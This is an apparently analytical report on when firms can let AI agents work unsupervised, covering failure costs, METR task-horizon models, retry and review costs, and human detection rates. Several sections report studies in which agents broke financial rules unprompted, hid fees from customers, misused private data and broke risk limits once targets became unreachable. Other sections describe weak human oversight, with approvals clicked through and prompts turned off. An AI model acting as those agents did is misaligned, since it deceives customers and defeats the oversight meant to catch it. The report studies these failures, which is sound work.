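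Neither the Canadian tribunal nor the Chinese court treated the AI as a legal person, yet Air Canada had to pay and the company in the Chinese case didn't. This is largely because Moffatt was a customer asking an airline about its own fares, while Liang was asking a general information service about a university it didn't run. Most firms that use agents to deal with their customers are closer to Air Canada's position.

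### Broken rules and unfinished tasks

When an agent does its job but breaks a rule along the way, the failure is much harder to notice than a deleted database. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, November 2026) studied this in an experiment with agents in five simulated settings: managing investments, quoting market prices, giving financial advice and credit, setting wages, and running an online platform. The agents acted through software tools, for example by placing a trade or setting a wage.

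The experiment had 828 cases, each with a rule that the agent could break. Some rules were numerical limits taken from real regulations, such as a minimum wage. Others prohibited deception, discrimination or the misuse of private data. In about a third of the cases, the agent had a business goal and nobody asked it to break the rule. In another third, the user asked it to break the rule. In the rest, the user's request was legitimate, but another character, such as a manager or client, pushed the agent to break the rule. For most rules, a program checked the agent's actions directly. A separate language model judged the few that depended on wording.

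All eight models broke rules, in anywhere from 8.5% of their actions for GLM-5 to 40.6% for a small version of Qwen2.5. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 10.7%. When nobody asked for a violation, rates still ranged from 10.1% to 29.5%. One test limited how much of a fund an agent could put into a single risky asset. No model exceeded the limit when the user told it to, but two did so more than 90% of the time when given only a target for returns.

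Some of the tests resemble the jobs in the table. In one, the agent designed an offer for customers in a region that had missed its profit target. The models hid a fee in 29% to 91% of their offers without being asked to deceive anyone. In another, an adviser agent had access to a client's transaction history but no permission to use it, much as a sales agent might have access to customer records. The models used the history at most 4% of the time on their own initiative, but 5% to 56% of the time when the user asked them to.

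Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 rounds and raised their targets after every ten. In the investment task, all eight models obeyed the limit for the first ten rounds. Once no permitted trade could meet the target, they broke the limit 87.5% of the time on average. They never broke it in a parallel run where the target stayed the same. If a firm stops auditing its agent after a clean month and later raises the agent's targets, that month is weak evidence of what the agent will do next.

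The experiment is evidence that an agent can break a rule without being told to, and that ordinary business targets can cause it. A firm can't use the percentages to predict how often its own agent will break rules, because Ling and colleagues wrote the cases so that the goal and the rule would conflict, which is less common in everyday work. All eight models are also older than the best ones available in December 2026.

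The violation rates exclude cases in which an agent took no action, which makes a large difference for GLM-5. When nobody asked it to hide a fee, it made no offer in 77% of cases and hid a fee in 36% of the offers it did make, or 8% of all cases. A firm would consider both a missing offer and a deceptive one failures, but they would cost it very different amounts.

An unfinished task is usually easy to see, and the firm's loss is roughly limited to the delay and the wages of whoever finishes the job. But an agent that breaks a rule still finishes the task, and its result may look better than an honest one. An offer with a hidden fee can attract more buyers, and a fund that exceeds its risk limit can earn more for a while. A manager who uses sales or returns to spot failures would then count the violation as a success. The eventual loss is also unrelated to the value of the task, since an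 advert that brings in $50 of sales can lead to a fine of thousands.

Suppose one agent leaves 5% of its tasks unfinished, and an employee completes each of them for $40. Its failures cost an average of $2 per task. A second agent finishes every task but breaks a rule on 0.5% of them, at a cost of $5,000 each time. It fails a tenth as often, but its failures cost an average of $25 per task. A firm that combined both kinds of failure in one rate would wrongly choose the second agent.

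### Cheap for the firm or cheap for everyone

A hidden fee can make the firm money, because the customer pays it and the firm keeps it unless somebody complains. Counting only the firm's own costs, this failure is even cheaper than a dull advert.

A useful test is whether the failure would still be cheap if the firm had to compensate everyone it harmed. Broken code in a copy that the firm deletes passes, because nobody outside the firm encounters it. A wasted sales call more or less passes too. But suppose an agent sends a pointless sales email to 10,000 strangers, and each spends ten seconds deleting it. The email fails the test, because the recipients together lose almost 28 hours, worth about $1,100 at $40 an hour, while the firm pays almost nothing.

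Liability narrows this gap only when people notice the harm, trace it to the firm and think it worth pursuing. Moffatt waited 15 months from booking the flights to the ruling, for $650.88. If only one misled customer in twenty went that far, Air Canada would pay an average of about $41 per misled customer, though each had lost about $651. An airline that looked only at its own costs could reasonably decide not to have anyone check the chatbot's answers.

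A firm can also have to pay for the harm all at once. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reports on two Chinese companies that used AI to mass-produce fake product endorsements on a social media platform. The posts were deliberate rather than an agent's mistake, but the harm fell in the same way. Each post was very cheap to make, and the platform and its readers bore the harm. A court in Hangzhou ordered the companies to pay the platform 100,000 yuan, about $14,700, but the order gave nothing to shoppers who had trusted the endorsements.

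## Why are narrow tasks easier to hand over?

A firm that can't make an agent's failures cheap can still let it work unsupervised if the failures are rare enough. For the wholesaler, cutting the failure rate from 5% to 1% raised the break-even loss from $160 to $760. Firms usually look for failure rates that low in narrow tasks, such as matching invoices to purchase orders. If a firm orders 200 chairs at $45 each, somebody has to confirm that the supplier, quantity and price on the invoice match the order before the firm pays.

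### Four meanings of "narrow"

Matching an invoice takes four steps. The agent reads the invoice, finds the order, compares the two and records the result. Because errors compound, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes four steps without an error 96% of the time, but forty steps only 67% of the time.

The job also needs few permitted actions, so the firm can limit the agent to marking an invoice as matched or sending it to a clerk. The agent can still choose the wrong action, so this does little to reduce the failure rate. It mainly limits the loss, since the agent can't delete a supplier's records or change a bank account number. But the firm has to consider what each action sets off. If the payment system pays every matched invoice overnight, marking an invoice as matched amounts to paying it. A short list of actions also gives little protection if one of them is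 running a program, which can do almost anything.

Predictable inputs also make a task easier to hand over. If a firm buys from ten suppliers who all use the same form, next month's invoices will look like last month's, and an agent that did well last month will probably do well again. With a thousand suppliers, some invoices arrive as crooked photographs, some bill for half a delivery, and some list delivery charges as if they were goods. The agent fails more often, and its past results are weaker evidence of how it will handle the next invoice.

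Finally, matching invoices to orders has a clear test of success. The quantities and prices either agree or they don't, so software can catch many of the agent's mistakes without a person. A clear test can still miss errors. If a supplier bills twice for the same chairs under two invoice numbers, both invoices pass because each one matches the order.

Many tasks have only some of these properties. Choosing next year's chair supplier may take a single step, but nobody can tell for months whether the choice was right. Rewriting a payroll program in another language takes thousands of steps, but the firm can check the result by running both versions on last year's wages.

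### When ordinary software is the better choice

If an invoice arrives as structured data with an order number, a few lines of code can look up the order and approve the invoice when the supplier is the same and the price is within 1%, without a language model. The code is cheaper and more consistent than an agent, and when it goes wrong, a programmer can find the faulty line. An agent becomes useful when the invoice is a photograph, or when the order lists "M8 hex bolts" and the invoice lists "hexagon bolts, 8 mm".

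Giving the easy cases to code raises the agent's failure rate. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 invoices a month, and code could have handled 8,000 of them. The agent gets 0.5% of those wrong and 3% of the other 2,000, so it makes 100 mistakes, or 1% overall. If the firm gives the easy invoices to code, the agent makes only 60 mistakes, but its failure rate is now 3%. Suppose also that reviewing an invoice costs $1, a reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, and repairing a caught mistake costs $5. The loss per uncaught mistake at which review breaks even then falls from $130 to about $47. The firm is better off than before, but it has more reason to review the agent's work.

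The set of tasks too messy for code but tidy enough for an unsupervised agent may also shrink, because an agent can write the code. For example, an agent can write a program to process invoices, and an accountant can test it on a few hundred old ones. The firm then no longer needs the agent for the invoices the program can handle.

### How METR measures the length of a task

Of the four properties, the number of steps has the most data behind it, based on how long tasks take people. The best-known measurements come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page last updated in May 2026, explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. The 50%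 time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It doesn't measure the agent's speed, and an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person.

METR counts work as one task only if nobody could easily split it. By this rule, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Matching a month's invoices might take a clerk several weeks, but it counts as thousands of tasks of a minute or two each.

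Horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher recalls that the longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The next version, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

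### Two models of how success falls with length

A 50% horizon doesn't tell a firm how often the agent will fail on a task of some other length. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer, which treats an agent's failure like radioactive decay. An agent that hasn't failed yet always has the same chance of failing in the next hour, however far it has got. In other words, its hazard rate is constant. If it survives each hour with probability s, it survives t hours with probability s multiplied by itself t times. The chance has to be one half at the horizon T, which gives

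P = 0.5^(t/T)

An agent with a 20-hour horizon has about a 3.4% chance of failing in each hour. To finish a 40-hour task, it must get through two 20-hour stretches without failing, which happens 25% of the time.

Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data and found that a falling hazard rate may fit equally well. An agent that has survived the first few hours then becomes less likely to fail in the next one, perhaps because it has understood the task. Hamilton's formula is

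P = exp(−ln 2 · (t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's formula, and with a smaller k the hazard falls faster. Hamilton estimated k at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models of the time and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.7, the agent's hazard is about 6% per hour after one hour and 2% after forty. The agent finishes the 40-hour task 32% of the time.

| Task length, with a 20-hour horizon | Ord: constant hazard | Hamilton: falling hazard, k = 0.7 |
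|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96.6% | 91.8% |
| 5 hours | 84.1% | 76.9% |
| 20 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 25% | 32% |

Hamilton's curve predicts fewer failures than Ord's formula on long tasks but more on short ones. For an agent with a 20-hour horizon, it raises the predicted failure rate on a one-hour task from 3.4% to 8.2%. The difference is larger at the reliability that an unsupervised agent usually needs. By Ord's formula, the same agent is 99% reliable on tasks of up to 17 minutes, but by Hamilton's, only on tasks of up to about three minutes.

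Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right, but the data doesn't settle the matter. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's S-shaped curve with an exponential decay like Ord's on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves fit about equally well, rank the models almost identically, and produce horizons of a similar size. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon that could decide between 17 minutes and three minutes. It says that it would need many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. A firm that wants 99% reliability therefore has to measure it on its own work.

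### What a long task costs

If an agent succeeds with probability P and can keep trying, it needs 1/P attempts on average. Stakenborg used this to compare an agent with an employee in a model published on 6 February 2026. The agent has a five-hour horizon, takes 80 steps for each hour of human work and costs $0.22 per step, while the employee costs $150 an hour. The model follows Ord's curve and also includes some human oversight and the higher cost of steps late in a long task.

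A one-hour task costs $43 with this agent. An eight-hour task costs $597, half of what it costs with the employee. According to Stakenborg, the agent becomes more expensive than the employee at 12 to 16 hours, and a 16-hour task costs $3,286 with the agent and $2,400 with the employee. The agent's cost then rises steeply because longer tasks take many more attempts. A 40-hour task takes 256 attempts on average, which brings the cost to $243,000 for work that an employee does for $6,000.

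A longer horizon helps much more than cheaper computing. On an eight-hour task, an agent with a one-hour horizon needs 256 attempts on average, while one with a five-hour horizon needs three. The price of a step would have to fall by almost 99% to save as much. Because the number of attempts depends only on the ratio of task length to horizon, doubling the horizon from five hours to ten roughly doubles the crossover, to about 27 hours. Stakenborg's estimate of 40 to 60 hours for a ten-hour horizon is therefore too high.

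A day later Stakenborg revised the model to use Hamilton's curve. If there is no oversight and the price per step is fixed, each attempt costs $17.60 for every hour the task would take a person. The agent then costs as much as the employee when it succeeds once in about 8.5 attempts. An agent with a five-hour horizon reaches that point on 15-hour tasks under Ord's curve and on 25-hour tasks under Hamilton's.

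The next table repeats the calculation with a 40-hour horizon, to match the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra. It keeps the February prices.

| Task | Employee | 5-hour horizon, Ord | 5-hour horizon, Hamilton | 40-hour horizon, Ord | 40-hour horizon, Hamilton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $427 | $369 | $162 | $176 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $180,000 | $13,700 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| 80 hours | $12,000 | $92 million | $176,000 | $5,600 | $4,300 |
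| 160 hours | $24,000 | $12 trillion | $7.2 million | $45,000 | $17,500 |

The crossover moves to about 124 hours on Ord's curve and 200 hours on Hamilton's, or about three and five working weeks. A 40-hour task that was far out of reach for an agent in February cost less than a quarter of the employee's wages by November.

At these crossovers, the agent fails more than seven times out of eight. The crossovers make sense only if somebody notices every failure at no cost, failed attempts do no harm, and each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. A fully autonomous agent gets one attempt, and the result takes effect. On a 40-hour task with a 40-hour horizon, that attempt costs $704 and fails half the time. The agent is cheaper than a $6,000 employee who never fails only if a failure costs less than about $10,600. A failure that wastes a week's work on an important project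 could easily cost more.

### How accurate is the newest horizon?

The 40-hour figure is uncertain. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour measurement as 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks were that long, and METR had often estimated the human time for those instead of measuring it. The November update adds longer tasks, but the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

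The human times are a weak point because the whole scale is based on them. METR normally averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a reported horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, and the crossover on Ord's curve could be anywhere from 54 to 284 hours. A firm can therefore be fairly sure that agents will manage longer tasks next year, but it can't tell from the horizons which tasks they can manage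 now.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed 26 models' results on METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty grows with length, and their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did. Between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a three-minute to a thirty-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller improvement than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

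Many office tasks take between two and thirty minutes, so this finding matters for narrow work. By Ord's formula, an agent with a thirty-minute horizon should succeed on 95% of two-minute tasks. If two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are about equally hard, it will do much worse. A firm that cuts a twenty-minute job down to five minutes may gain very little reliability, and might gain more by tidying up the inputs. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they point out that the relation between length and difficulty could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those METR had tested.

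METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, in that they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues in which the time a task takes a human was a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed, across a broad range of economic tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred those estimates from a different index of AI ability, so the conversion may explain part of the gap, but a gap that large is hard to explain by conversion alone.

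The November update includes some tasks without a clear test of success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct results, which is easier in coding and maths, where software can check the answer. If so, tasks with a clear test are easier to hand over both because firms can catch failures more easily and because models have had more practice at them.

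### Trying again

The cost model assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, but METR's data suggests otherwise. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results. It then succeeds on half of all first attempts, as its horizon implies. But if the first attempt fails, a second succeeds only one time in six, because most failures happen on tasks the agent can't do. If the second also fails, a third succeeds one time in ten. After ten attempts, about a third of the tasks would still be unfinished, compared with one in a thousand if the attempts were independent.

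Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across many models. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Stakenborg's average number of attempts is therefore too low, and a firm should usually give a task to a person after one or two failures.

This consistency also helps the firm avoid failures. If an agent always fails on credit notes, the firm can find that out and stop giving it credit notes, much as the wholesaler could review only the applicants with shared names.

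Retrying also works only if someone or something notices the failure. Suppose a test catches 90% of wrong results, and the agent retries until the test accepts a result. With a 20-hour horizon and Ord's curve, the agent gets 3.4% of one-hour tasks wrong, and only 0.35% of the accepted results are wrong. On 40-hour tasks, 75% of attempts are wrong, and so are 23% of the accepted results. Each failed attempt is another opportunity for a wrong result to get through, so a test that is good enough for a narrow task may be too weak for a long one.

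### Splitting the work

A firm might try to make a long task narrow by cutting it into short ones. Suppose it divides a 40-hour task into eight five-hour pieces and gives them to an agent with a 20-hour horizon. On Ord's curve, the agent gets each piece right 84% of the time, but its chance of getting all eight right is 25%, the same as for the undivided task. If the hazard rate is constant, splitting alone does not raise the chance of completing the whole task.

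On Hamilton's curve, splitting a task can even make the agent less likely to complete it. With eight pieces, the agent gets each one right 77% of the time but all eight right only 12% of the time, compared with 32% when it does the whole task in one go. This is because the agent is most likely to fail soon after it starts, and each piece is a fresh start.

The benefit comes from checking each piece before the next one begins, so that after a failure the agent repeats five hours of work instead of forty. If the checks are perfect and free, and the attempts are independent, computing costs fall from $2,816 to $837 on Ord's curve and from $2,171 to $915 on Hamilton's. In practice, checks cost money, and human checks can cost more than the computing.

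Each handover between pieces of work also has a cost. Stakenborg includes this cost and finds that a 24-hour task is cheapest when split into four to eight pieces. With a five-hour horizon, splitting the task this way reduces the agent's cost from 4.3 times the employee's to between one and two times, so the employee is still at least as cheap. An agent working on the seventh piece also has no information about the first six unless somebody passes it on.

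### Are agents getting more expensive?

Stakenborg's calculations assume a fixed price per step, but the agents with the longest horizons may also use far more computing. Ord raised this possibility in December 2025 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which divides the cost of a task at the edge of a model's ability by the hours a person would need for it. Ord took the figures from a METR chart that shows how a model's horizon grows as spending per task rises.

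At their cheapest, the models on the chart cost between 40 cents and $40 for work that would take a human an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. Longer tasks cost much more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's older model o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and notes that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high.

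A reply to Ord draws the opposite conclusion from the same organization's data. It compares the cost of each task a model completed with the cost of having a person do it. Near the 50% horizon, recent models cost about 3% as much as people, and this share hadn't risen as horizons grew. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon doubled about every three months.

The two analyses differ because Ord used the maximum amount a model was allowed to spend on each task. That budget must cover the longest tasks the model completes, which may take a person four hours or more, while Ord divided it by a horizon of about two hours. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range.

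The reply is the better guide to what a firm would pay, because firms pay for the computing an agent uses, not for its budget. But it mostly counts successful attempts, and a model may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap. When failures were included, costs rose for some of the models that reason at length before answering. Even so, an agent that fails half the time and spends as much on failures as on successes would cost only about 6% as much as a person.

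Stakenborg's figure of $17.60 for each hour of human work is about 12% of the employee's wage. If 3% is more accurate, the crossover on Ord's curve moves from about three times the horizon to five times. This matters to a firm choosing between an agent and an employee, but it doesn't change the break-even loss, which doesn't depend on running costs.

### Parts that depend on one another

Liebau argues that a job becomes hard to check mainly because its parts depend on one another, and that its length matters less.

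A clerk can check each of 500 matched invoices without looking at the others, so checking twice as many takes twice as long. Suppose instead that an agent plans a conference with ten parts, such as the venue, the programme and the catering. A reviewer spends ten minutes on each part and five minutes on each pair of parts to see whether they conflict. Ten parts form 45 pairs, so the review takes almost five and a half hours. A conference with twenty parts has 190 pairs and takes about 19 hours to review. These figures are too high for most real plans, where only some pairs of parts could conflict, but review time still grows faster than the number of parts.

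METR's data can't show whether agents fail because tasks are long or because their steps depend on each other, since METR leaves out work that splits easily. A typical long task in its collection is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Ord's and Hamilton's curves may therefore reflect interdependence as much as length. For a long job made of separate pieces, a firm should apply the curves to one piece at a time and expect a few pieces to fail rather than the whole job.

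Work with many interdependent parts can still be easy to check. The rewritten payroll program has thousands of parts that depend on one another, but the firm can check them all at once by comparing the new payslips with the old ones. The only equivalent test of the conference plan is to hold the conference.

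## What does human review cost, and what does it catch?

The wholesaler's reviewer was assumed to spend nine minutes on each background note and catch 80% of the wrong ones. The 80% figure was generous. In experiments from 2026, people caught between 5% and 76% of an agent's less obvious errors, depending on the task, how the screen presented the work and how long they had been reviewing.

### Four forms of review

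A firm can have a person approve each action before the agent takes it, check every finished result, check a random sample, or check only the unusual cases that software flags. The table gives the estimated cost of each option to the wholesaler at $40 an hour, assuming that the agent takes 20 actions per note, each action takes 16 seconds to approve, and a person reading a finished note catches 80% of errors. The unusual cases are the tenth of applicants that share a name with another company. The agent gets 41% of the notes on these applicants wrong.

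| Form of review | Cost per note | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | $3.60 | Harm that only several actions together cause |
| Check every finished note | $6.00 | A fifth of the wrong notes, and anything the agent did while writing them |
| Check a random 15% of notes | $0.90 | 88% of the wrong notes |
| Check applicants with shared names | $0.60 | About a third of the wrong notes |

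Approving actions is the only form of review that can stop harm while the agent is still working. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did all its damage in nine seconds, so a check of the finished job would have come too late. But a long task may involve hundreds of actions, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approving every one "impossible by construction".

Reviewing a random sample prevents few losses, because the agent is still fully autonomous on every note outside the sample. The sample is mostly useful for showing the firm when the failure rate changes. At 1,000 notes a month and a 5% failure rate, reviewing 15% of the notes turns up about six wrong ones. If a change in the company register pushed the failure rate to 20%, the review would turn up about 24, and the firm would soon know that something had changed.

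Reviewers who miss errors also make the agent look better than it is. If they catch 39% of wrong notes, a 5% failure rate looks like about 2%. The credit team's audit target of 394 clean notes in a row is enough only if the auditor notices every failure. An auditor who notices 39% of failures would need about 1,010.

Handing unusual cases to a reviewer is the cheapest form of review in the table because most of the agent's mistakes here happen to involve applicants who share a name. Reviewers never see mistakes in cases that look ordinary, including the 18% of wrong notes that concern applicants with unique names.

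### Approving one action at a time

Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how often people approve requests like this. They showed 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set.

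With a plain approval prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds. With a full log of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 32.5% and took 39 seconds. The best display explained what the earlier steps and the pending action would do together. People who used it approved 24% of the unsafe requests and took 33 seconds, although its advantage over the log could be due to chance. They also refused 14% of the harmless requests, up from 8% with the plain prompt.

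At $40 an hour, a reviewer's decision costs 18 cents with the plain prompt and 37 cents with the best display. If one request in 200 is unsafe, the best display pays for itself when an unsafe action costs more than about $120, not counting the cost of the extra refusals.

Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert. Real reviewers may approve hundreds of harmless actions before they see a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test closer to those conditions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, its coding agent, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one of the usual permission requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session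 and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real programmer. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure, since it was replacing these prompts with an automated check. But its usage records suggest a similar habit among users, who approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command but reject 39% of its plans. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review, and people may reject a plan as a matter of taste. Still, the gap suggests that users read more carefully when an agent asks one substantial question than when it asks dozens of small ones.

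According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission prompts or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that human review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, the prompt told the user too little, for example by naming a routine-looking script without showing what it would do. The reports only cover cases that went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often review fails.

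In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure, so not all of these approvals show trust. A firm whose staff review this way pays for the staff time these interruptions take but gets little supervision in return.

### Checking finished work

A reviewer who reads a finished result has more context, but the agent's mistakes are harder to spot among many correct steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three small studies of this at Microsoft Research, with 12 participants in each. In one task, participants used a web agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't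 find the price of a youth ticket and guessed it, and only half of those participants noticed.

In the second study, participants judged answers the agent had already produced. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. They took between six and a half and nine minutes per answer, or $4.30 to $5.80 at $40 an hour, which is almost as much as the wholesaler pays to catch 80% of errors.

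People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. In the third study, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but didn't make their judgments meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people who used the old display. A firm that measured only its reviewers' speed and confidence would have counted the redesign as an improvement.

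Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found the same overconfidence among people who could inspect and run the work. They gave 36 people six programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a test, and in two it passed the test but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence four or five out of five.

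Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups each had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents didn't help. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on repairs, so a firm shouldn't expect to double its detection rate by doubling the time it allows.

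Participants' attention also faded quickly. They caught half of the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when one correct task came in between. The samples are tiny, but the results fit what a participant in the preliminary interviews said: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Evidence from real work is scarcer. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human and a team of agents ran three X-ray experiments, and the human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the specialized agents introduced. The agents also corrected one another, so the human probably never had a chance to catch some of these errors. But the human noticed that the measurements were drifting toward the wrong kind of structure, which led the agents to find a bias in their data collection. A reviewer who catches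 only one error in eight may still be worth paying if the errors caught are expensive. The detection rate in the cost formulas counts all failures equally, so a firm should also ask what share of its losses review prevents.

Reviewers miss errors partly because agreeing is easier than disagreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favorable view of AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists several known remedies, all of which raise the cost of review. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the AI's, or give a written reason whether they agree or disagree. The firm can also reduce their workload and audit a sample of their approvals.

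### When reviewers miss most errors

The next table uses three of these detection rates in the wholesaler's calculation. The agent still gets 5% of notes wrong, and review still costs $6. The third column gives the average cost per note for the credit team, which loses $1,000 on each uncaught failure. Without review, that average would be $51.

| Detection rate | Break-even loss | Cost of a reviewed credit note | An employee is cheapest when a failure costs more than |
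|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as assumed before | $160 | $17.40 | Never |
| 39%, hidden defects in code | $318 | $37.70 | $3,120 |
| 13.6%, dangerous commands | $892 | $50.27 | $1,420 |
| 5%, dangerous commands after 50 prompts | $2,410 | $54.53 | $1,300 |

At a detection rate of 13.6%, review saves the credit team 73 cents per note instead of $33.60. At 5%, review costs more than it saves, so the supervised agent isn't the best choice at any level of loss. The wholesaler should then let the agent run alone if a failure costs less than $1,300, and give the notes to an employee if it costs more. The rule that a firm must keep human review wherever failures are neither cheap nor rare therefore applies only if review catches enough failures to cover its cost. If it doesn't, the firm should not use the agent for that work.

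These detection rates come from other tasks, so they are only a rough guide to how well a person would check a background note. The table also assumes that every review takes nine minutes, while a person who clicks "approve" out of habit takes seconds. Suppose a ten-second glance costs 11 cents and catches 13.6% of the wrong notes. It breaks even when a wrong note would lose the firm just $26, so it easily pays for itself on credit notes. But the average credit note then costs $44.38, about $27 more than the $17.40 it costs with a careful reviewer. A manager who counts the glance as a careful review might budget for the lower figure.

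Better agents may make this problem worse. If the agent's failure rate falls to 1% and reviewers relax until they catch only 13.6% of failures, the break-even loss rises to about $4,400. A firm can measure its reviewers' attention by planting known errors in the work they review, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

### How much of an agent's cost is review?

Human oversight can cost far more than the AI model. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide with model prices from July 2026, estimates that oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of an agent doing a customer service task in banking, while model fees make up 20% to 25%. Halving those fees would cut the variable cost by 10% to 12.5%.

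For opening bank accounts, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10% to 20% of the agent's runs. If both estimates applied to the same task, reviewing 15% of runs would cost about three dollars for each dollar of model fees, and reviewing all of them would cost about $20. McKinsey still estimates that the full cost of opening an account could fall from $50–$150 per customer to $10–$30, even with two to four teams of people providing oversight.

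McKinsey advises companies on AI, and it gives no data to check these estimates against. The estimates also cover only one industry, where mistakes are expensive and regulators watch closely. Model fees are a much bigger expense in coding, according to the guide.

Review becomes even more expensive when an agent needs several attempts. Suppose reviewing each attempt takes a fifth of the time an employee would need to do the task. If the agent succeeds one time in five, the firm pays for five reviews per success, which together cost as much as the employee. Stakenborg calls this the verification floor. Even with free computing, an agent can't cost less than the employee unless its success rate is higher than the share of the task's time that a review takes.

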